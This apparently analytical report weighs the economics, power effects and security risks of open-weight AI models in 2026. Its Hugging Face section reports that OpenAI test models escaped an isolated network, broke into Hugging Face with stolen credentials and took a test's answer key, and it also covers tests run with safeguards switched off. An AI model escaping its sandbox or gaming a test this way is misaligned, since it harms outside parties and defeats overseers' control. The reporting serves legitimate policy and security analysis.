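The clearest gain is that people who have downloaded a model can keep using it even if the supplier withdraws it or an order like June's against Anthropic cuts off access. But a downloaded copy stays the same while leading models improve. If the length of task that leading models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a copy that matched the best model when it was downloaded will handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the best model can a year later (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10). Downloaded weights therefore protect users well against losing access for a few weeks, but much less well against losing it permanently.

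Published weights also protect users better against a technical cut-off than a legal one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US government would examine Chinese open models for intellectual property theft and could sanction the companies behind them. An American bank that already had the weights of a sanctioned company's model could still run it, but the bank's lawyers would probably tell it to stop.

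Users keep their private data in-house only if they run the model themselves, as Hugging Face's security team did in July. A company that rents an open model from a cloud provider sends its requests to that provider, as it would otherwise send them to OpenAI.

Adaptation can matter most to people large developers have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers with no phone signal diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on their phones. Neither group needs a frontier model, so publishing a huge one does little for them directly, although developers can use it to train smaller ones.

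Being able to inspect a model's weights mainly benefits researchers. They can study its internal calculations and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is impossible with a closed model once its developer has changed or retired it. The weights alone don't show them what data the model was trained on.

Lower prices are the benefit of publishing weights that reaches the most people, because anyone with enough chips can sell access to a published model. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla counts as the first rise in an open model's list price. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host selling the same model, at least for versions whose weights were already public, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay more or switch models. Competition between hosts removes the developer's mark-up, but it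 can't push the price below the cost of the chips.

### What the developer keeps

A developer can publish every weight and still hold back a lot, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro that autumn. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot had the model practise tasks in hundreds of fields, using the company's own simulated workplaces, scheduling software and quality checks. Anyone who downloaded K3 in July had the same starting point, but not Moonshot's practice tasks, staff or chips.

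The extra training made a large difference. K3 scored 0.9 per cent above the average model on Agent Arena, a ranking that estimates how well models do in real users' sessions, while K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 per cent above it (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). That put K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

Moonshot also chose when to publish the weights. It sold access to K3 for eleven days before publishing them, according to the cloud company Spheron, and to K3.1 Pro for twelve. A delay this short hardly affects the capability lag, but developers don't have to keep it short, or publish their next model at all. Publishing weights also doesn't give outsiders access to the more capable models a company may be using internally.

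Outsiders did make K3 faster. The firm Inferact trained a small helper model that guesses the next several words, which K3 then checks all at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a free program for running models, reports that this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. An independent contributor also sped up part of Moonshot's published code, and vLLM's developers tested and adopted the change within a day. A community can evidently make a published model much faster and cheaper to run, but there is less evidence that it can turn K3 into K3.1 Pro.

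### Who can run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits (half a byte) each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, and the extra numbers needed to decode them bring the download to 1,560 gigabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026). The AI chips' memory should hold all of it, with space left for the users' text.

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them hold 1,128 gigabytes, which is too little for Kimi K3, but sixteen hold 2,256. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user reports running the model on sixteen, spread over two machines. vLLM's developers say it fits tightly on eight of the newer B300 chips, which each have about twice as much memory. In their *Kimi K3* guide, they recommend several machines for real traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to the cloud company Northflank.

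To see what this costs, assume that every chip rents for $5 an hour and that a host charges $10 per million tokens for the same model. Both are invented round numbers. Eight chips then cost $40 an hour, or $960 a day, so running the model privately breaks even at 96 million tokens a day:

break-even tokens = cost of the chips ÷ price per token

| Set-up | Chips | Cost per year | Break-even tokens per day |
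|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, with newer chips | 8 | $350,000 | 96 million |
| Smallest, with older chips | 16 | $701,000 | 192 million |
| Moonshot's recommendation for heavy use | 64 | $2.8 million | 768 million |

An office of 500 people who each use 50,000 tokens a day uses 25 million a day in total. It would pay a host $250 a day, or $960 a day for its own eight chips, plus the wages of anyone hired to maintain them. A team whose agents work day and night could easily pass the break-even point, if eight chips could handle that many tokens.

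Halving the rent on the chips halves the break-even volume, and halving the host's price doubles it. The cost per token also depends on how busy the chips are. At 370 tokens a second, one person with sixteen chips to themselves would produce 1.3 million tokens an hour for $80, or $60 per million. Hosts can charge much less because they share the chips among many customers.

In practice, therefore, only governments, well-equipped universities and companies with heavy, steady use can run K3 privately. Most others can choose who hosts it, which still protects them from a single supplier's prices and refusals. They can also run a smaller model. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below it.

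### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after K3's debut, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models had appeared four days earlier.

The signatories argued that when many organisations can build on an advanced model, developers, cloud providers and companies that sell applications all face more rivals. They said that customers can then change supplier without losing what they have built, and that competition prevents the gains from AI from going to only a few. They asked for more compute for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also asked the government not to treat distillation in general as theft. They conceded that a developer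 loses control of published weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The letter contains no figures, but an opponent accepts part of its argument. Replying for Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". His agreement is better evidence than anything the signatories wrote, because his company loses business to open models. His qualification matters because the large enterprises that spend the most on AI have been the slowest to switch to open models. He rejected the letter's claims about safety and defenders.

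The first signatories gave up very little by signing. Tom's Hardware points out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the model developers among them already published weights. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) describes how signatories benefit from open models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, reduces its dependence on one closed supplier and can rent out its cloud to users of open models. Venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that could never afford to train a large model. Nvidia gets more buyers for its chips.

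OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that these leaders in closed models would gain the most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed about a day later, over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 3 August the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page had passed 270 names, including Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, but not Anthropic itself.

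The letter commits nobody to publish anything, and OpenAI and Google, which both signed it, went on selling closed models. Signing was therefore less contrary to their interests than it first appears, which makes their signatures weaker evidence. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI shared a position with Anthropic against the advocates of open models. Since OpenAI moved from that position to signing the letter within days, it probably did not change its plans much. The 270 names show that a ban would have been unpopular with the industry, but they are little help in judging whether open weights reduce concentration.

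### When "open" AI helps large firms

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that openness can strengthen the largest companies. Their *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, divides AI into models, data, labour, development software and computing power. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend a model. But building one from scratch, or serving it to millions of people, still takes resources that few organisations have. They conclude that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that companies often use the language of openness in ways that increase it.

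A company gains when the products its customers use alongside its own get cheaper. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a customer pays $100 for AI, of which $60 goes to a closed developer and $40 to the owner of the chips. An open model of the same quality costs $50, with $10 going to the host and $40 to the chip owner. If the lower price leads the customer to use twice as much, the chip owner gets $80. Publishing model weights can therefore make the market for models less concentrated while sending more money to chip and cloud companies, whose markets are already more concentrated.

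Free development software works similarly. Most AI researchers build their models with PyTorch, which Meta created. Work done elsewhere therefore fits easily into Meta's systems, and new engineers arrive already knowing its tools.

Part of the argument is now out of date. Moonshot has produced a leading open model, apparently with a small fraction of the training compute that xAI used for Grok 4, although in 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone outside the largest companies could do so. The part about serving models at scale has held up better, as the cost of running K3 shows.

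Mozilla's 2026 findings support the criticism on two points, and they are stronger evidence because Mozilla signed the letter. Mozilla compared sixteen notable releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences. None came with the recipe for its training data, so all sixteen are open-weight models, not open-source ones. A scientist can test how such a model behaves but can't check whether it was trained on a benchmark's questions, and only the developer can rebuild it.

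OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved and suggests that it is probably better to measure the openness of each component separately. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an approved open-source licence, though this doesn't mean that they meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A legislator who wants to exempt open models from a rule would do better to list the parts that a developer must publish than to write "open source" into the law. Otherwise a company could claim the exemption by publishing only the weights.

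SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the figures behind the 12-point gap in Mozilla's survey of 1,494 developers in May 2026. Among developers using open models, 51 per cent had them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63 per cent of those using closed models. The gap is smaller across all developers surveyed, because more of them use open models (79 per cent) than closed ones (71 per cent). About 40 per cent of all developers surveyed had an open model in production (0.79 × 0.51), and about 45 per cent had a closed one (0.71 × 0.63).

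The gap grows with company size, from one percentage point in small businesses (53 per cent against 54) to sixteen in large enterprises (57 against 73). SlashData infers that money and expertise are not the obstacle, since large enterprises have the most of both. Large enterprises also want support contracts and security certificates, which closed developers include as standard but which don't come with downloaded weights. Only 17 per cent of developers complained that open models performed too poorly, while 27 per cent complained about the cost of infrastructure. If SlashData is right, publishing better weights would do little to change which companies large enterprises pay, although a company that hosts open models well could.

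### A small number of sponsors

Customers pay for very little of the work on open models. Mozilla estimated in July that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned 4 per cent of the revenue, while the Open Source Initiative gives 20 per cent of use and also 4 per cent of revenue. On those figures, a token from an open model earns between a twelfth and a sixth as much as a token from a closed one. Users benefit from the lower prices, but the next model then depends on sponsors, who could stop funding it.

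Meta has changed its position on open weights twice. It began giving away its Llama models in 2023, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release, and its leading model of spring 2026 was closed. That summer the company moved back towards open weights. Each position suited Meta at the time, because free models undercut rivals that depend on subscriptions, and a closed model is worth more once it is good enough to sell.

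Nvidia announced in March that it would spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to 吕, but Lambert expects that funding to end now that Huang has resigned. In mid-November Alibaba, one of the largest publishers of open models, launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). This was less of a reversal, because Alibaba has often kept its strongest models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max.

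That leaves much of the current open frontier to Moonshot, which depends on chips it may not be able to keep using. Chinese developers can't freely import Nvidia's best chips, so they have rented them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas chips completely. Moonshot was already short of compute in July, when it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions for that reason three days after K3's debut,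 Yicai reported.

To estimate how this would change the capability lag, suppose Moonshot is the only source of leading open models, and each new one is 64 days behind the frontier when its weights are published, as K3.1 Pro was. The lag then averages about 155 days with a release every six months and about 247 days with one a year. At METR's doubling time, the longer lag raises the leader's average advantage in task length from a factor of 2.7 to 4.8. The lag would be shorter than this estimate if DeepSeek or an American developer also released leading open models in between, and longer if Moonshot's models were further behind at release because the company trained them with less compute.

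The rule therefore brings two aims into conflict. Amodei supports chip controls because he wants to keep China's government from taking the lead in AI, and he thinks that danger is the same whether or not Chinese developers publish their weights. But the controls would also reduce the supply of open models for everyone else. A government that wants both tight chip controls and a strong open alternative will have to find another way to fund the alternative.

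### Whether Chinese open models spread power or move it

Publishing a Chinese model's weights spreads control over how the model is used, but it moves another kind of power. If a hospital in Nairobi relies on an American closed model, the developer or the US government could end its access, as many users outside the United States found out in June. If the hospital switches to Kimi on a local company's machines, neither the US nor the Chinese government can easily shut it off, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, never sees the patients' records.

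Control over future versions has moved to China. Moonshot decides which languages and skills the next Kimi is good at, what it refuses to discuss and whether to publish it. The Chinese government has influence over Moonshot and could forbid the release. The hospital's copy would then keep working but become outdated. If the hospital instead rents Kimi through Moonshot's own service, it only replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one.

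An outside user is still better off with both kinds of supplier than with either alone, because each limits what the other can demand. This holds even if neither has good intentions, as long as the user has a legal right to use both and enough spare money and staff to switch. That legal right was in doubt in the United States last summer. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against one. Huang argued that American firms should be free to use Chinese models and called the talk of hidden back doors in them a misconception, but nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to rule out back doors.

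We also can't learn much about the Chinese state's power from published weights. Amodei notes that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security ministry. China could publish more models than any other country and still keep its best for surveillance.

### Public compute, a research commons and competition law

Even after a model's weights are published, only those with enough chips can train the next one, but governments could buy some of that capacity themselves. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. None of Mozilla's sixteen notable releases had included all three.

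The cost of a publicly funded open model depends on how close to the frontier a government wants it to be. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $5 an hour, Epoch's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 comes to about 4 million chip-hours, or $20 million. At the same rates, its speculative estimate for Grok 4 comes to about 350 million chip-hours, or $1.7 billion. A small country could afford the first, even if the failed experiments cost several times as much as the final run. The second is a large sum for most governments, and it would buy a model that was at the frontier in mid-2025. A public programme can keep a decent open model available after the private sponsors leave, but it probably can't produce the best models.

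Public compute has two weaknesses. If a government buys Nvidia's chips or rents them from the big cloud companies, it pays the firms whose position worries it. That may be one reason so many sellers of hardware and cloud services signed a letter asking for such programmes. Public compute also gives officials a say over who may train a model. Given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a legislature should want an independent body to allocate the machines, on terms that a minister can't change at short notice.

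A research commons like the one Konwinski wants would supply what companies don't release with their weights, including documented training data, practice tasks, working methods and people who know how to use them. These would be more useful to outsiders than another set of weights because they would let a university attempt its own K3.1 Pro. They are also harder to share, partly because much training data is under copyright or contains personal details. The largest companies could take everything in the commons and return nothing, though requiring users to share their improvements might help. Those companies could also hire the commons' best researchers at several times the salary, a problem that long-term funding would help with. Bostrom's objection applies more strongly here than to weights, because sharing training methods is more like the openness he thought would make the AI race closer.

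Competition law deals with the market, which is what publishing weights has changed least. Authorities can act against exclusive contracts, stop a cloud company from favouring a developer it partly owns, and block mergers. They can't create a good rival, and their cases often take years, during which a lead of a few months can become more durable. Competition law also doesn't restrain governments, and in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, healthy competition among suppliers made the state stronger.

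Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would leave the Herfindahl index for chips unchanged because the two companies sell different things, so an authority that looked only at the index would allow it. But Nvidia could use the site to disadvantage its rivals' customers, for example by promoting models that run best on its own chips. At present a model can reach several chipmakers' customers at once, as K3 did by running on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips on the day its weights came out. Huang promised to keep the site open to all, but that promise would not legally bind later managers, and he has already left. An authority could make the promise a binding condition of the sale, along with equal treatment for rival chips and a right for developers to move their models elsewhere. This would be easier to do before the deal closes.

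## Judging whether attackers or defenders gain more

A published model reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. Delangue and the companies behind July's open-weights letter expect defenders to gain more, while Amodei thinks attackers may well gain more. Both sides can be right about different kinds of attack, because some defences take hours to put in place and others take years.

### What makes knowledge useful to attackers

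Researchers argued about whether releasing a model helps attackers or defenders more before any model could hack. When OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own text generators anyway and that defenders needed GPT-2 itself to study.

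In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether lessons from software apply to AI. They define the offence–defence balance of a piece of knowledge as the relative benefit it gives to attackers and defenders. How much attackers benefit depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Publishing a model's weights mainly helps people who could not afford to train one.

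Defenders' gains also depend on how many people will start working on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how much it costs to spread. Software favors defenders on these points because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix out over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear engineering is the worst of the three for defenders, since a design for enriching uranium helps a country build bombs but not shelters.

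Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does, because much misuse of AI exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that a software update can't change. Criminals had already used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone.

The debate has since returned to software because some AI models can hack. Shevlane and Dafoe considered software relatively favorable to defenders, mainly because fixes spread easily. That is still true for websites and self-updating phones, but not for old equipment in a power station or a hospital. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in such equipment on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

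### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A model that explains how to commit a crime adds little risk if a search engine explains it equally well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this point into a method with six steps. Its 25 authors were mostly academics, but they included employees of Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla. One of their examples was the use of AI to find flaws in software:

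1. **Name the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states might use a model to find flaws automatically.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers had used other automatic tools for years.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations protect their systems in several layers and pay people who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The authors knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model for this.
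5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They can run the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders would keep better tools than attackers, would invest in using them, and the balance would not change dramatically as models improved.

The authors judged this marginal risk low. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They point out that those six studies therefore had not shown an added risk, but this does not mean there was none.

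The result depends heavily on what a release is compared with. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, each slightly better than the last, and each release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.1 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what people already have, yet together they have added a full percentage point. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard what others are about to publish and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer weighing one release can reasonably compare it with the models already available, but a legislator writing a rule for every developer should consider the combined risk from all their releases.

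### How long a flaw stays open

A simple model shows which part of a software defence matters most. Suppose attackers and defenders both learn of a flaw on day 0. Then

days exposed = day the fix is installed − day an attack exists.

If an attack exists on day 1, and defenders take 3 days to write a fix and another 30 to install it, they finish on day 33 and are exposed for 32 days. If AI made writing both the attack and the fix instant, they would still be exposed for the 30 days it takes to install the fix.

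| Case | Attack exists | Days to write the fix | Days to install it | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Day 1 | 3 | 30 | 32 |
| Instant attack | Day 0 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Instant fix | Day 1 | 0 | 30 | 29 |
| Both instant | Day 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Both instant, with faster installation | Day 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Attackers knew of the flaw 60 days earlier | Day −60 | 3 | 30 | 93 |

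Better AI for either side changes the result by only a few days, while faster installation cuts it by weeks. Attackers also have little time left to save. By May 2025, the NCSC was warning that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had shrunk to days.

Defenders gain most from AI in two situations. One is when they use it to find a flaw before attackers do, which prevents the long exposure in the last row. The other is when one organisation runs the whole service and can install a fix at once. A website has no installation time, so its exposure in the starting case is 2 days, and an instant fix reduces that to zero.

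The model leaves out how often attackers try. Suppose an exposed system has a 0.1 per cent chance of a break-in each day. Over 32 days, the chance of at least one break-in is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.999³²). If cheap AI agents raise the daily chance to 1 per cent, the chance over the same 32 days rises to about 27 per cent. To bring it back to 3 per cent, the defenders would have to cut the exposure to about three days.

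AI can also make updates take longer to install by finding too many flaws at once. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If a hospital's staff can test and install 30 updates a week but 40 arrive, 120 will be waiting after 12 weeks, and a new one will take four weeks to reach the front of the queue. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to get ready for a surge in updates.

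Defenders can't just let an AI agent install every update. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, explained why in September, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an attack works, and usually loses nothing when it fails. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made a system safer. It also works on live systems, where a bad update can shut down a hospital just as an intruder could, so someone has to assess each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon therefore expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term, though he thinks defenders can start with low-risk uses such as summarising reports of new threats.

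Publishing a model's weights helps attackers write attacks and defenders write fixes, but it does much less to get those fixes installed. A government that wants to help defenders could probably do more by paying hospitals to replace equipment they can't update.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known evidence in this debate began with ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system has to turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. In the original study, published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17 per cent) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 per cent), according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

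In July, OpenAI ran the test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the most they could do, it reduced their refusals and left out the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The models worked in an isolated network where they could install software packages but not browse the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied the packages and used it to get out of the network. OpenAI (2026) says they then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and further flaws, and took the answers.

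Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives most of the dates:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The attack begins |
| 13 | The attack ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing who was responsible |
| 18–19 | OpenAI staff begin to see signs that their models had escaped |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it |
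| 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
| 28 | OpenAI adds that the models had also got into four accounts on other services |

Most of the agents' actions failed, but they tried so many routes so quickly that a few successes were enough. They don't seem to have been trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, noted that whenever the agents gave a cloud service a destructive command, they requested only a simulation. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

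Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused a large part of this work, so the staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

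Delangue argued, before he knew who the attacker was, that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said, as quoted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. After OpenAI's admission, Delangue added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

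### What the intrusion is evidence for

Guardrails did hinder the defenders. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that looking for software flaws is not necessarily misuse, so a developer has to distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones that look alike. Willison complained that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to defend against an attack by OpenAI's models. He wrote this before Hugging Face disclosed that the models that had refused were Anthropic's, but he raises a reasonable wider concern that limits meant to make people safer may leave their software less secure.

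Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, the open model, to reconstruct the attack after their monitoring system had detected it. The reconstruction mattered because it showed which credentials the intruder had touched. The refusals delayed this investigation but did not affect detection. Some accounts exaggerate the open model's role. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, for example, says that it succeeded in defusing the danger.

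The case also gives only weak support to the idea that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. The defenders' model, GLM-5.2, was roughly level with GPT-5.5, while the attackers included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model. GLM-5.2 was still good enough, probably because reading a log of an attack is easier than devising the attack. An intruder that had hidden its tracks might have been harder to follow.

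Faster alerts may have mattered as much as either model, and they are a cheaper improvement. The intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend's alerts had reached people too slowly.

The attacker was a closed developer's system, so the intrusion doesn't show how much risk published weights add. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues more broadly in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that guardrails constrain people who follow the rules and hardly anyone else. If the threat is a state, an insider or a laboratory that has turned off its own models' refusals, limiting what defenders can use adds almost no safety.

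That is true of those three attackers, but most criminals are neither states nor AI developers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, who need the least help. OpenAI could turn off its own models' refusals, but a small criminal group has to bypass them, buy access from someone who has bypassed them, or download a model without them. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse to process real attack commands, and it would be useful to that group for the same reason.

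Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack, though it did not argue against safety measures on hosted models. Hugging Face had the staff and chips to do this, but a small hospital probably doesn't. Such organisations may get more help from a closed developer that has vetted them in advance than from published weights. OpenAI has since let Hugging Face into a programme for vetted organisations.

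### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Until the autumn, there was little evidence of the wave of attacks that officials had predicted. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but by late September nobody had reported a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding.

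Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two November statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI against weaknesses that were already known. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

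Martin also mentions an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of the AI attack programs the NCSC describes. That program was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

It is unclear how much of the rise in attacks comes from open models. The NCSC says attackers combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to other companies' hosted models, so some attackers are using closed models. Much of the hacking software was also originally made for legitimate security testing, and it would be available even if no one published a model's weights.

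Suppose half of the extra attacks use open models, and 60 per cent of the attackers behind them would have bought resold access if no open model had been available. Open models would then be responsible for 20 per cent of the increase (0.5 × 0.4), not the 50 per cent a simple count would give. If resold access were expensive or unreliable, and only 10 per cent would have switched to it, the share would be 45 per cent. These numbers are invented, but an estimate of marginal risk needs both the share of extra attacks that use open models and the share of those attackers who would have switched. The second is especially hard to find out.

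The developer of a closed model can find and shut down a reseller's accounts, but nobody can withdraw a model that has been downloaded. Developers' misuse reports don't show whether attackers prefer closed or open models, because each developer sees only the misuse of its own models. Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's reports and adds that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

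Two of Kapoor and colleagues' answers from 2024 are now out of date. They knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models to find flaws, but the NCSC now names open models as one of the main ingredients in AI-assisted attacks. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but Hugging Face did not have that advantage when defending itself in July. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that most criminal groups would adapt commercial and open-source models, and that capable open releases would probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack.

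The attacks seen in the autumn used less capability than the best models now have. On 1 December, the NCSC described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that followed many good security practices and had no deliberate way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the results for three OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra broke through in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median cost of $168.

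Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). No security staff were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The NCSC says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it thinks the latest models could "perhaps likely" get into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards.

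The institute estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. If the lag runs from November, when the newest of the tested models came out, the first open-weight models with that ability would arrive between March and May. That gives defenders a few months to take old systems off the internet and learn to install urgent fixes within hours, as the NCSC now advises. Closed weights help defenders during that time only if they make those changes.

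### Amodei's reply and the case of biology

Amodei answered the open-weights letter within days, in a post for Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He pointed out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. He instead wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before it is released.

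The letter's signatories say that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but he thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". He also thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can't easily control or monitor their use, or withdraw them.

Biology is his main example. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development and production.

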